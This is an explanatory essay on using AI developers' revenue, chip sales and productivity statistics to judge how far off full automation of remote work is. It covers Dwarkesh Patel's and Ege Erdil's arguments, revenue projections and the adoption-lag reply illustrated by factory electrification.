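# AI revenue and measured economic impact as evidence of how far off full automation is

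## What revenue and productivity figures measure

Forecasters can try to judge how far artificial intelligence is from doing all human work by testing AI systems or by looking at economic data. Economic data here means AI companies' revenue, what happens inside the firms that buy from them, and whether a country's output per hour of work is rising faster than it used to.

AI systems pass examinations and solve set problems that defeat most professionals, yet spending on them is very small compared with what people are paid. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest AI developers, at a rate of about $105 billion a year in August 2026. The podcast host Dwarkesh (2025) estimates in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, earn tens of trillions of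 dollars a year. The revenue is therefore about one per cent of those wages, or less. People disagree about whether so small a fraction shows that AI is still far from replacing the workers, or whether revenue simply lags behind what the systems can do and reflects only part of it.

### Full automation of remote work

Most of these forecasts use full automation of remote work as their milestone. This means AI can do every task of the jobs that people can do from a computer, at a cost employers would accept. A system that drafts a contract but needs a lawyer to find out what the client wants would not qualify, nor would one that does the whole job for ten times the salary. The definition excludes jobs such as nursing and plumbing, so a great many human jobs would remain after AI reached this milestone.

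Dwarkesh uses a similar standard. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to completely automate, say, 95% of knowledge-work jobs. This is slightly looser, because 5% of those jobs could remain, and slightly broader, because some knowledge workers do part of their work in a laboratory.

Excelling at tests is a much lower bar than doing a job. A test has a written question, a way of marking the answer, and usually the information needed to answer it, but most jobs aren't set out that way. As Dwarkesh points out, people learn much of what they need at the company where they work, and each person's tasks change from day to day. He admits that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work, but it did not.

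Automating AI research is a separate milestone. An AI company might have systems that write its code and run its experiments well before those systems could do an accountant's job. Some people who expect full automation soon think this will happen, and that the automated researchers will then work out how to automate everything else. Dwarkesh finds this very implausible. Revenue is poor evidence on the question, because a company that uses such a system in-house earns no revenue from that use, and the only trace in its accounts is a larger computing bill.

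Comparisons between AI revenue and wages use the wage bill, the total wages employers pay for a kind of work in a year. The wage bill is a rough upper limit on what AI could earn by doing that work. If a country has 100,000 bookkeepers earning $50,000 each, the wage bill is $5 billion, and employers would not pay more than that for AI that does the same bookkeeping. They might pay far less. If several companies sell equally good AI bookkeepers, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of the computing, and AI might earn only $500 million, a tenth of the wage bill, even after automating the whole occupation. Revenue could also exceed the original wage bill, because people may buy much more bookkeeping once it is cheap. The ratio of AI revenue to wages therefore does not measure the percentage of work that AI has taken over.

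### From capability to statistics

A system's ability to do something useful changes a national statistic only after firms deploy the system, users pay for it, and statisticians record the result. Users may gain more from the system than they pay. Each of these steps can make the statistic understate the system's usefulness, or occasionally overstate it.

A firm may use little AI because deployment takes effort. It has to find out that the system can do the task, get its records into a usable state, decide who checks the output and perhaps reorganise jobs around it. The adoption lag is the time between a technology being able to do something useful and being widely used for it. A firm may also use little AI because of a capability gap, meaning something a competent human worker can do and the system can't, however hard the firm tries. The two look the same from outside, and much of the disagreement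 is about which one explains the low use.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of how much people use AI. People use free chatbots, and AI developers use their own models, without paying. If prices fall as fast as use grows, revenue stays flat even though AI does more work. Spending can also exceed the value of the work AI does. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) repeats an anonymously sourced report that one company spent half a billion dollars in a month on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, after failing to set usage limits for its employees. This is one anecdote and may be wrong in the details, but if it is true, Anthropic's revenue rose by half a billion dollars whether or not the employees did anything valuable with Claude.

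Economists call the gain beyond the price consumer surplus. A self-employed translator who pays $20 a month for an AI subscription and saves ten hours, each worth $40 to her, gets $400 of benefit, but the developer records only $20 of revenue. You and Bye treat revenue as a "real-world handle on the usefulness" of current AI. That seems fair if revenue is taken as a minimum, because customers who know what they are buying think it worth at least what they pay. Revenue doesn't measure how much more the AI is worth to them.

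National accounts miss more of the gain, for reasons unrelated to AI. *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook, includes coffee breaks and machine downtime in hours worked. If an employee uses AI to finish her work by three o'clock and then chats until five, her hours and output stay the same, and so does measured productivity.

The Bureau's headline productivity series also exclude general government, households and the non-profit institutions that serve households. Statisticians estimate output in these sectors mainly from workers' earnings, a method that almost guarantees little or no measured productivity growth. The nonfarm business sector, which also excludes farms, made up about 76% of GDP in 2023. If an AI system halved the time a public tax office needs for each return, the gain would not appear in that sector's productivity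 figures.

### Run rate and booked revenue

Almost every headline about AI companies' revenue gives a run rate, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. Booked revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a period that has ended. The two figures differ widely when a company is growing fast.

A hypothetical company that bills about $110 million in January and grows by 22% a month will bill about $1 billion in December. Its run rate is then $12 billion, which is December's billings multiplied by twelve, but its booked revenue for the year is only about $5 billion. The run rate measures the current pace of sales, while booked revenue measures what customers paid for over the whole year. The two would be equal if sales were flat. Anthropic gave its run rate at the end of 2025 as about $9 billion, while Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts its booked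 revenue for that year at $4.59 billion.

Companies have some freedom in how they calculate a run rate because, unlike booked revenue, it isn't governed by standard accounting rules. Willison describes the usual method as multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12. According to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, instead adds usage fees from the past 28 days multiplied by 13 to monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. Multiplying also magnifies accidents. Willison notes that the half-billion-dollar month would add $6 billion to a run rate calculated by multiplying by 12. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published You and Bye's analysis, warns that its own revenue series for OpenAI and Anthropic comes mostly from media reports, which may have the dates or amounts wrong.

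Sales through middlemen also make AI companies' revenues harder to compare. Many customers buy AI through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which rent out computing. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company passes on $80. According to You and Bye, Anthropic would book the full $100 as revenue, while OpenAI would book only the $80 it received. The same sale would therefore add a quarter more to Anthropic's reported revenue than to OpenAI's.

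### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that doesn't come from using more labour or capital. Capital means the machines, buildings, software and other assets that firms use in production.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates the difference with three companies that dig trenches. Alice's company digs a mile a day with ten workers. Bob's digs a mile a day with two workers and an excavator, so its labour productivity is five times as high. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so Bob spends the same as Alice and their total factor productivity is equal. Carlos's company also has two workers and an excavator but digs a mile and a half a day, so its total factor productivity is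 50% higher than theirs. The reason might be better scheduling, better training or something unidentified.

For a whole economy, statisticians work with growth rates:

growth in total factor productivity ≈ growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in labour)

Say output grows by 4%, capital by 5% and hours by 1%, with capital taking 40% of income and labour 60%. Capital accounts for 2 points of the growth and labour for 0.6, which leaves 1.4% for total factor productivity. Labour productivity grew by roughly 3%, the 4% less the 1%. The gap of 1.6 points comes from each worker having more capital to work with. (The Bureau also adjusts labour for the skills and experience of the workforce, which this example holds constant.)

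When a country builds many data centres, its workers have more capital per hour worked, and labour productivity can rise for that reason alone. A rise in total factor productivity would be better evidence that the country is producing more from the same inputs. It still wouldn't show that AI was the cause, because total factor productivity growth is the output growth left over after accounting for labour and capital, which also includes the effects of better management, economies of scale and measurement error. The calculation also assumes competitive markets in which each input earns what it contributes, which is at best roughly true.

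### Why developer revenue, chip revenue and GDP do not add up

AI developers' revenue, chip makers' revenue and AI's contribution to GDP are different quantities that overlap, so adding them together counts some of the money more than once.

A law firm pays an AI developer $100. The developer spends $55 of it on renting computing from a cloud company. That share is roughly Anthropic's ratio of computing costs to revenue in the first half of 2026, based on Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The cloud company spends $30 on a new chip. The developer, the cloud company and the chip supplier report total sales of $185, but only $100 came from a customer outside the AI industry.

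GDP, by contrast, is the sum of value added, which is what each business sells minus the energy, materials and services it buys in. The $100 is a bought-in service for the law firm, so if the firm's own sales don't change, its value added falls by $100. The developer's value added rises by $45 (its $100 less the $55 for computing) and the cloud company's by $55, so the three changes cancel out. The chip is equipment rather than a bought-in service, so it adds $30 to GDP as investment if a domestic company made it. If the cloud company imported the chip, GDP doesn't change. If AI lets the lawyers take on more clients and the firm bills an extra $400, GDP rises by $430 with a domestic chip. AI's contribution to GDP therefore ranges from nothing to $430 across these cases, although developer revenue is $100 and chip revenue $30 in all of them.

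Cloud companies bill customers for Claude, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) describes. Anthropic then pays those same companies for computing. Analysts have to remove these overlaps before they can estimate the size of the market. You and Bye cite one such estimate, by the research firm Exponential View, of about $175 billion a year for all generative AI as of June 2026. That is about 0.15% of world GDP, which the World Bank puts at $118 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The percentage gives a sense of scale, but it isn't AI's share of world output because it compares sales with value added.

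Companies buy chips before they have customers for the computing power, often with investors' money. High chip sales are therefore much better evidence of what the buyers expect AI to earn than of what it is doing now.

### Four readings of the same figures

Dwarkesh argues that AI able to do what knowledge workers do would spread quickly and earn trillions of dollars, so the far smaller sums that developers earn show that AI still falls far short of that ability. Others reply that firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, so revenue trails well behind what AI can already do. A third group argues from weak-link production, in which the tasks done worst or slowest limit total output. They conclude that most of the value will arrive only when AI can do the last few tasks, so we should expect modest figures even shortly before full automation. A fourth group looks at how fast revenue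 is growing rather than how large it is. They reason that if revenue keeps tripling every year, which You and Bye take seriously but do not forecast, AI will have reshaped the entire economy within about six years.

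## The case that low revenue means full automation is far off

The case rests on two separate arguments. Dwarkesh Patel compares what AI earns now with what human-level systems would earn, and concludes that nobody has built such systems yet. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil (2025) projects AI revenue forward until it matches the wages it would replace, and uses that date to estimate when full automation will arrive. Erdil is a forecaster who worked at Epoch AI and then co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work.

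Neither of them thinks AI will disappoint in the long run. Dwarkesh describes himself as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". They think full automation is one or two decades away, which is far off only by the standards of people who expect it before 2030.

### Why human-level AI would earn trillions

Dwarkesh starts by noting that firms hire strangers all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky. Employers must judge a candidate from a CV and a few hours of conversation, and a bad hire is expensive. He compares hiring to what economists call a lemons market, where buyers struggle to tell good products from bad ones. Companies still pay tens of trillions of dollars a year in wages.

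A human-level AI system would be much easier to hire than a person. It could read a company's messages and shared files in minutes and learn whatever other copies of it had already learned there. A firm that had found one good AI worker could start another copy without the risk of hiring an unproven candidate. Dwarkesh concludes that such systems would spread very quickly and that firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on them. Firms spend far less than that, so he infers that current systems must lack abilities that human workers have. He calls the usual alternative explanation, that firms are slow to adopt new technology, "cope".

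He borrows a comparison from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who likens AGI to highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants. They fit into a new economy almost at once, and AGI would be able to do whatever they do. Ordinary software spreads slowly partly because customers have to work out what to use it for and rearrange their work around it. An immigrant engineer does most of that herself by asking colleagues how things work, learning the firm's systems and finding something useful to do.

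Byrnes extends the comparison to whole populations in the discussion under *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*. When a population grows through births or immigration, demand and production rise for nearly every product, and goods get cheaper as producers gain experience. He expects AGIs to have the same effect. A commenter objected that people consume things for their own sake and AI systems do not. Byrnes answered that demand can also come from ambitious projects, such as curing cancer, and that programmers could give AI systems these projects as goals. For example, Jeff Bezos spends about $2 billion a year on rockets, and the economy still works fine.

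This strengthens the argument, because it means AI workers wouldn't have to wait for existing firms to reorganise. Dwarkesh made the same point to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that if JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to use a data centre full of geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies.

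Dwarkesh has also been a customer, and he told Amodei that he had spent years trying to build tools for his podcast with language models. Picking the best clips from a transcript should suit the models, since the input and output are both text. He rates their work at about seven out of ten and still hires people, because he can coach a person over several months and can't coach a model in the same way. This is one anecdote, but an adoption lag doesn't explain it very well, since he wanted the tools, knew what they were for, and didn't need a legal department's approval.

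A biologist gave Dwarkesh another example. Part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem that developers could easily train a model to solve. Dwarkesh thinks this overlooks why people employ the biologist. Other laboratories prepare their slides differently, and her job includes many other small judgements like this one. Training a model for each would cost more than it saved, whereas a person can learn them from a short explanation.

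As further evidence, Dwarkesh points out that AI developers pay outside suppliers for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this would be a waste of money if they expected their models to learn on the job soon. Amodei told him that the environments are meant to help models generalise. Early language models began to generalise only once developers trained them on a wide range of internet text, and he expects a wide range of practice tasks to have a similar effect. If Amodei is right, the spending is weak evidence about whether models will soon learn on the job.

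### The size of the gap

Dwarkesh writes that the revenue of AI labs is "4 orders of magnitude off", meaning too low by a factor of 10,000. This overstates the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $30 billion at the end of 2025, and 10,000 times that is $300 trillion, well over twice annual world output.

In the interview with Amodei, Dwarkesh puts human wages at about $50 trillion a year, roughly 1,700 times the labs' revenue. Erdil's figure for remote work alone, $20 trillion, is about 670 times that revenue. Even the smaller gap is large enough to support Dwarkesh's conclusion that current systems aren't human-level.

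The correction matters more to someone estimating when full automation will arrive. Closing a gap of 10,000 times takes about 13 doublings, and closing a gap of 1,000 times takes about 10. If revenue doubled every year, the error would change the estimate by more than three years. The gap is also shrinking. Erdil's figure is now about 190 times the $105 billion that You and Bye reported for August 2026.

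### From "not yet" to "far off"

Low revenue could show only that human-level AI doesn't exist yet. Amodei agrees that it doesn't, and told Dwarkesh Patel that everyone in Washington would know if a "country of geniuses in a data center" existed. He still thinks one will probably exist within one to three years, and that revenue would then take time to catch up.

Dwarkesh relies on the history of the field to argue that full automation is far off, and not only that it hasn't happened yet. Researchers have repeatedly solved what looked like the last obstacle, such as general understanding or reasoning, and each time AI turned out to be less useful than they had expected. He thinks the current obstacle is continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience on the job. Reaching human level at it, he thinks, may take another five to ten years. He expects AI developers to earn hundreds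 of billions of dollars by 2030 but to need further advances before they earn trillions. He expects AGI in a decade or two.

This is a reasonable guess, but low revenue is weak evidence for it. A system that lacked one ability might earn almost as little as a system that lacked five, because in both cases a person has to stay in the job. We therefore can't infer how many obstacles remain from revenue of $30 billion. Amodei doubts that continual learning is an obstacle, since models can already take in the equivalent of days of reading in a single session.

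The immigrant comparison is also limited because it concerns the most employable immigrants. A foreign doctor may need years to requalify, however good she is. AI systems face legal barriers too, since they can't hold a professional licence, sign a contract in their own name or answer for negligence. These barriers would delay the adoption of even a system with every human skill. But bookkeeping, programming and much other remote work need no licence, so the law could hardly hold spending on AI down to a thousandth of wages.

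A shortage of chips is a more serious complication. Erdil estimates that all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could perform about 4 × 10²¹ calculations a second, and that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵. On those figures, the chips matched four million brains, which running day and night would equal the hours of about 17 million full-time workers. At $50,000 each, those workers would earn roughly $840 billion a year.

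So even if someone had released a human-level system that needed only as much computing power as a brain, there would have been too few chips for it to earn trillions immediately. The estimate of the brain's computing power could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Still, $840 billion is 28 times what the two largest labs were earning a year later, when there were more chips. On these figures, the chip shortage explains a good part of the gap, and Dwarkesh's explanation is still needed for the rest.

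### Erdil's wage-bill threshold

Erdil thinks that most arguments for short timelines extend an unspecified trend. People see AI becoming more impressive and feel that not much is left to do. No benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, and nobody knows how impressive a system must be to automate it. A forecaster who instead extended the trend in labour's share of US income would conclude that automation is a century or more away.

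Erdil prefers revenue as a measure because customers pay for the abilities that matter in jobs. In a podcast from early 2025, he and Matthew Barnett, then both at Epoch AI, explain why those abilities differ from the ones that impress us. (Barnett expects faster progress than Erdil does.) Proving theorems is impressive because few people can do it, but for the same reason mathematicians' pay is a tiny part of the wage bill. Most wages pay for things nearly everyone can do, such as adapting a plan when circumstances change. Evolution has had a very long time to perfect many of these ordinary skills, so they may be the hardest for machines to match. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

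Erdil chooses the revenue of NVIDIA, which designs the chips that most AI developers use. NVIDIA publishes accounts every quarter, and it sells to large technology companies and other buyers as well as to AI labs. He then needs to know how much revenue would correspond to full automation of remote work, and builds a threshold from the wage bill:

US output of about $27 trillion × 60% that goes to labour × 46% of wages in jobs that people could do from home ≈ $7.4 trillion a year

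The 46% comes from a 2020 estimate by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman. It counts jobs that people could do from home, whether or not they do. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying the US figure by four gives about $30 trillion. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because remote-capable jobs account for a smaller share of wages in most other countries. The size of this cut, one third, is Erdil's judgement.

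### Three ways to extend NVIDIA's revenue

The simplest projection assumes a constant growth rate, and on that basis Erdil estimates that NVIDIA would reach the threshold in seven to eight years. A rough calculation gives a similar result. He estimates that spending on NVIDIA's AI chips was about $100 billion in 2024 and says the company's annualised revenue was rising by about $20 billion every quarter, which suggests about $150 billion a year in early 2025. The threshold is 133 times as high, or just over seven doublings, so NVIDIA would reach it in about seven years if its revenue doubled every year.

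Erdil thinks a constant percentage growth rate is unrealistic, because NVIDIA's revenue had been growing in a straight line since early 2023. If revenue rose by $20 billion a quarter, or $80 billion a year, it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, which he considers far too pessimistic.

Erdil's preferred curve lies between the two. When revenue grows in a straight line, the percentage growth rate halves each time revenue doubles. Erdil assumes instead that the rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes 1/0.7 years, or about 1.4, and the third takes about 2. The seventh takes 8.5 years, and all seven together take 26 years.

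This version lowers the growth rate in steps. A smooth version lowers it continuously. Let R₀ be revenue today, R revenue at some later time and g the growth rate today. After n doublings the growth rate is g × 0.7ⁿ. Since n is log₂(R/R₀), this becomes:

growth rate = g × (R/R₀)⁻ᵃ, where a = log₂(1/0.7) ≈ 0.515

Revenue therefore rises at a rate of dR/dt = g × R × (R/R₀)⁻ᵃ. Solving this for the time it takes to reach a target revenue R* gives:

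years = ((R*/R₀)ᵃ − 1) / (a × g)

For revenue that is currently doubling once a year, g is ln 2, or about 0.693. With R*/R₀ at 133, the smooth version gives 32 years, or 2057. It takes longer than the stepped version because growth starts to slow during the first doubling instead of after it.

The result depends heavily on the 30%. Here is the same formula with other values:

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion |
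|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 17 |
| 30% | 32 |
| 50% (a straight line) | 191 |

Straight-line growth takes 191 years here, compared with 250 above, because the formula starts at a growth rate of one doubling a year, which is somewhat faster than adding $80 billion a year.

Erdil says that the exact figure affects the date but that any slowdown leads to multi-decade timelines. On these numbers, a small slowdown would not. If growth fell by 10% per doubling, NVIDIA would reach the threshold in about ten years. Growth would have to fall by about 23% per doubling for the wait to reach 20 years. Someone who agrees with Erdil that growth will slow could still expect full automation in the mid-2030s.

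### The 20-year median and the supply of computing

Erdil's median is about 20 years, or 2045, 12 years earlier than the date from the smooth version of his preferred curve. His median also depends on an estimate of how much computing AI would need to do everyone's remote work.

Erdil thinks that AI's advantage over people in speed and cost, once it can do a task, is smaller for tasks that are more like ordinary jobs. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at the kind of online research that AI agents were doing in early 2025. He therefore expects the first systems that can do all remote work to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it now.

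If the price of computing keeps falling at its recent rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ calculations in 20 years. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy about 10²⁶ calculations a second, roughly ten times his estimate for all human brains combined. He takes that point as a reasonable default for when AI's work will overtake human work in economic importance.

The two estimates are more consistent than the 12-year gap between them suggests. On the smooth curve, NVIDIA's revenue reaches about $9 trillion after 20 years, close to the $10 trillion of spending that Erdil assumes. There could therefore be roughly enough computing by 2045, even though NVIDIA's revenue would still be less than half the wage-bill threshold.

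But the computing estimate is also consistent with a much earlier date. If the world's supply of computing grew at a steady percentage rate from its 2024 level to 10²⁶, it would match all human brains after about 15 years. Remote workers are only a fraction of humanity, so it would match their brains sooner. However, AI systems might use computing much less efficiently than brains do, and $10 trillion a year is an extraordinary amount to spend on data centres. It is hard to get more than a rough order of magnitude from this method.

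Erdil gives about a 30% chance that remote work will be fully automated within ten years, which is the timeline constant growth would imply. His main reason for thinking it will probably take longer is that very fast growth usually slows down. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, and then growth became about ten times slower. He counts at most two doublings since 2000, after inflation. His own upper limit of $10 trillion for today's revenue would allow nearly three, because US prices have not quite doubled in that time, but that is still far fewer than the ten doublings of the 1990s.

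Internet revenue growth slowed much more sharply than Erdil expects AI revenue growth to. If internet revenue had followed his 30% rule from 2000, it would have reached about $70 trillion by 2025, more than half of world output. He thinks AI can avoid a sudden stop because automation would spread across the whole economy, and its proceeds would pay for more chips and more automation. He doesn't expect this to speed things up until AI has already automated much of the economy, and he doubts that AI research alone could do so earlier.

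### If AI labour costs less than the wage

The $20 trillion threshold assumes that customers would pay about as much for AI as they now pay people. But competition could push the price down towards the cost of computing, as in the bookkeeping example.

Amodei told Dwarkesh that he doesn't expect prices to fall to cost. He expects the industry to resemble cloud computing, where three or four firms compete and still make a profit, because so few companies can afford to develop leading models. In his simplified example, a developer earns $150 billion from computing that costs it $50 billion. But even in this example, the price is three times the cost of the computing, and the wage of the person replaced isn't a factor.

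Erdil's own figures show how low such a price could go. If $10 trillion buys ten times the computing power of all human brains in 2045, the equivalent of one brain costs about $100 a year. With Amodei's threefold markup, a customer would pay $300. An AI industry that had automated everything and did the work of a billion remote workers at that price would earn $300 billion, or 1.5% of the threshold.

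Lower prices would also lead people to buy more. Suppose AI does remote work for a tenth of the wage. If customers then buy three times as much, AI revenue would be 30% of the old wage bill. They would have to buy ten times as much for revenue to match the wage bill. They might eventually do so, but AI would then be doing ten times as much remote work as people do today, and would have passed the milestone well before that.

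The price might stay close to the wage at first, if early systems need a lot of computing and chips are scarce. But the scarcity would then limit how much work AI could do, so revenue would still be below the wage bill. Either way, revenue would reach the threshold only once the technology was fully deployed, whereas the milestone requires only that AI can do the work at a cost employers would accept. Erdil's method is therefore likely to give dates that are too late.

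The error could be large. If the threshold is $10 trillion, the 30% curve reaches it in about 21 years instead of 32, and if it is $2 trillion, in 8. A guess about prices can therefore account for the entire difference between Erdil's forecast and a fairly aggressive one.

This problem affects Dwarkesh's argument less. If developers sold AI labour at a hundredth of the wage, $30 billion of revenue could pay for $3 trillion worth of human work. But if AI were doing that much work, it would be obvious from the number of people it had replaced, whatever it cost. The objection does undermine his assumption that human-level AI would have to earn trillions, because firms might adopt it as fast as he expects but pay far less.

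### What chip sales leave out

NVIDIA's revenue is an odd measure of how much work AI does. A commenter on Sharmake's Effective Altruism Forum repost of Erdil's essay objects that the revenue measures the resources going into AI rather than what AI produces.

Chip buyers have to guess future demand, because data centres take a year or two to build. Amodei told Dwarkesh in early 2026 that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would go from $10 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if he ordered $1 trillion of computing for that date and revenue came to $800 billion, he said, the company would go bankrupt, so he ordered much less. Chip sales can therefore grow faster than AI's usefulness when buyers are optimistic, or slower when a wrong guess could bankrupt them.

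Erdil also compares NVIDIA's revenue with a threshold that measures something different. The $20 trillion is what customers might pay for AI labour, and only part of that would reach a chip maker. If 30% of it went to chips, NVIDIA's revenue would be $6 trillion when AI earned the full wage bill, and the 30% curve would get there in 16 years instead of 32.

Using AI developers' revenue would remove the mismatch, but it makes the forecast more sensitive to whether growth slows. Erdil puts the AI industry's revenue in early 2025 in the low tens of billions of dollars, and in his conversation with Barnett he estimates that OpenAI's revenue was roughly tripling every year. If revenue started at $20 billion and tripled annually, it would reach $20 trillion in a little over six years, close to the seven or eight years he gets from NVIDIA. If growth slowed by 30% with each doubling, as Erdil expects,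 it would take 60 years, and the two forecasts would differ by almost three decades.

Limited manufacturing capacity is one reason to expect chip sales to slow. In *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), an interview with Erdil and his Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, Dwarkesh puts AI's share of the most advanced chip production at about 5%. Manufacturers can raise AI output quickly by diverting capacity from phones and other products, but going from 5% to 100% allows only a little over four doublings, and Erdil's threshold requires seven. Unless prices rose a great deal, the rest would have to come from new factories, which take years to build. Besiroglu adds that the computing used to train models could grow by perhaps another three or four orders of magnitude before it absorbed a sizeable share of world output.

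### How the forecasters have changed their minds

Erdil's estimate has fallen quickly, and revenue is one of the reasons he gives. *AI Timelines*, a written debate from November 2023, gives three median estimates of how many years it would take for AI to be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said 4. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said 13, and Erdil said 40.

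By early 2025 Erdil had cut his estimate to 30 years. He told Barnett that in the debate he had expected the leading labs to take about ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion or $100 billion, and that they now seemed likely to do it by 2028 or 2029. (OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in 2026.) He called this faster revenue growth probably the most informative development of the previous year, more informative than progress in mathematics, where he had also been too pessimistic. In a later comment on the debate with Cotra and colleagues, he said he hadn't cut the estimate further because progress on agency and on staying coherent over long tasks was still roughly what he had expected.

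His April 2025 essay then gave 20 years. He told Dwarkesh the same, naming 2045 for a system that could do literally everything a remote worker does. Besiroglu's estimate is about five years earlier.

Erdil had expected the labs' growth to slow as they became larger, but he told Barnett that it had slowed only a little, less than he had expected. Barnett asked whether a forecaster who keeps revising in one direction should move the whole way at once. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised often enough to infer a bias, but the small slowdown is still awkward for an argument that relies on growth slowing down.

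In February 2026, Dwarkesh put the same argument to Amodei with a larger wage figure of $50 trillion. Besiroglu told Dwarkesh that he gave OpenAI perhaps a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion in revenue, and that this wouldn't change his mind much but $500 billion would. Erdil was more cautious about drawing conclusions from large sums. He pointed out that people pay trillions of dollars for oil, and nobody concludes that oil is about to transform the world economy.

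## The reply that slow adoption hides capability

Dwarkesh assumes that firms would quickly pay for AI that could do their employees' work. Many people who expect full automation soon reply that firms don't change that fast. Firms have sometimes taken decades to make good use of technology that plainly worked, and in the meantime it did little for productivity. The same slowness could explain why AI revenue is so low.

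### What slows firms down

Even if an insurance company found that an AI system could read a claim, check it against the policy and write to the customer, the company couldn't start using it the next morning.

An AI system needs access to the company's software and to its data, which may be in several old databases. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that setting this up is "fiddly". The person doing it may have to change security permissions before the AI will run, or rewrite an old program that checks code before release. Amodei said AI can do the rewriting, but a person has to ask for it.

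These connections make a model much more useful. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave an example in a written debate with the investor Michael Burry and Dwarkesh, *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* He had been using AI to research costs, such as the price of launching a given mass into orbit. He could have done this with earlier models, but only by going back and forth between the model and everything else. Use rose once models could search the web and connect to other software. Clark says programming already had this advantage, because a programmer can generate code with a model, check it and use it in one continuous process.

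A large company also has to get the system approved by its legal, security and compliance staff, and then arrange access for everyone. Amodei's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It is very easy to set up, but he says individual enthusiasts and young startups still adopt such products many months before "a large enterprise that does food sales".

Liability is another worry. If an accountancy firm files a wrong tax return, it may have to compensate the client whether an employee or an AI system made the mistake. Insurers know roughly how often accountants make mistakes, but they can't know this about a model that came out last month.

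Employees have to learn which tasks they can trust the system with and how to check the rest. The company may then need to reorganise. If AI cuts an hour's work on an insurance claim to ten minutes, but a manager still approves claims at a weekly meeting, customers will wait nearly as long as before. To shorten the wait, the company has to change who approves what, and some managers may not like that.

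Firms also have a reason to wait for a better version. Clark said that Anthropic often tells policymakers that today's AI is "the worst it will ever be", and a buyer who believes this may wait. Suppose it costs $1 million to connect an AI system now, and the system would save $400,000 a year. If next year's model will cut the cost to $500,000, waiting a year saves $500,000 and loses $400,000. The firm is better off waiting, even though the system is already worth buying. If the cost would then halve again, waiting a second year would save only $250,000, so the firm would buy after the first year. Rapid progress can therefore hold down revenue for a while.

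### Factory electrification

The standard historical example is electric power. By the 1980s, computers had spread through American offices without any visible rise in productivity growth. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos, or electric generators.

Factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883 (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). David reports that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. The factory share was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929 (David and Wright 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*).

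Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the factory ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

Factory owners who bought large electric motors mostly used them at first to turn the old shafts. Devine describes a Connecticut textile mill where, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing belts. The mill gained power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor stayed the same.

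The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They no longer needed the ceiling shafts, so they could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without shutting down the rest.

David's main explanation for the delay is that all this worked best in a new building, and it didn't pay to scrap a factory designed for steam while it was still serviceable. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes another part of his explanation, which is that architects and engineers had to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places, and it took time for enough people to gain experience.

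The gains were large when they came. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

They attribute only part of the rise in productivity growth to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers more reason to hire carefully and keep experienced workers. Some other countries electrified without any such rise in productivity growth.

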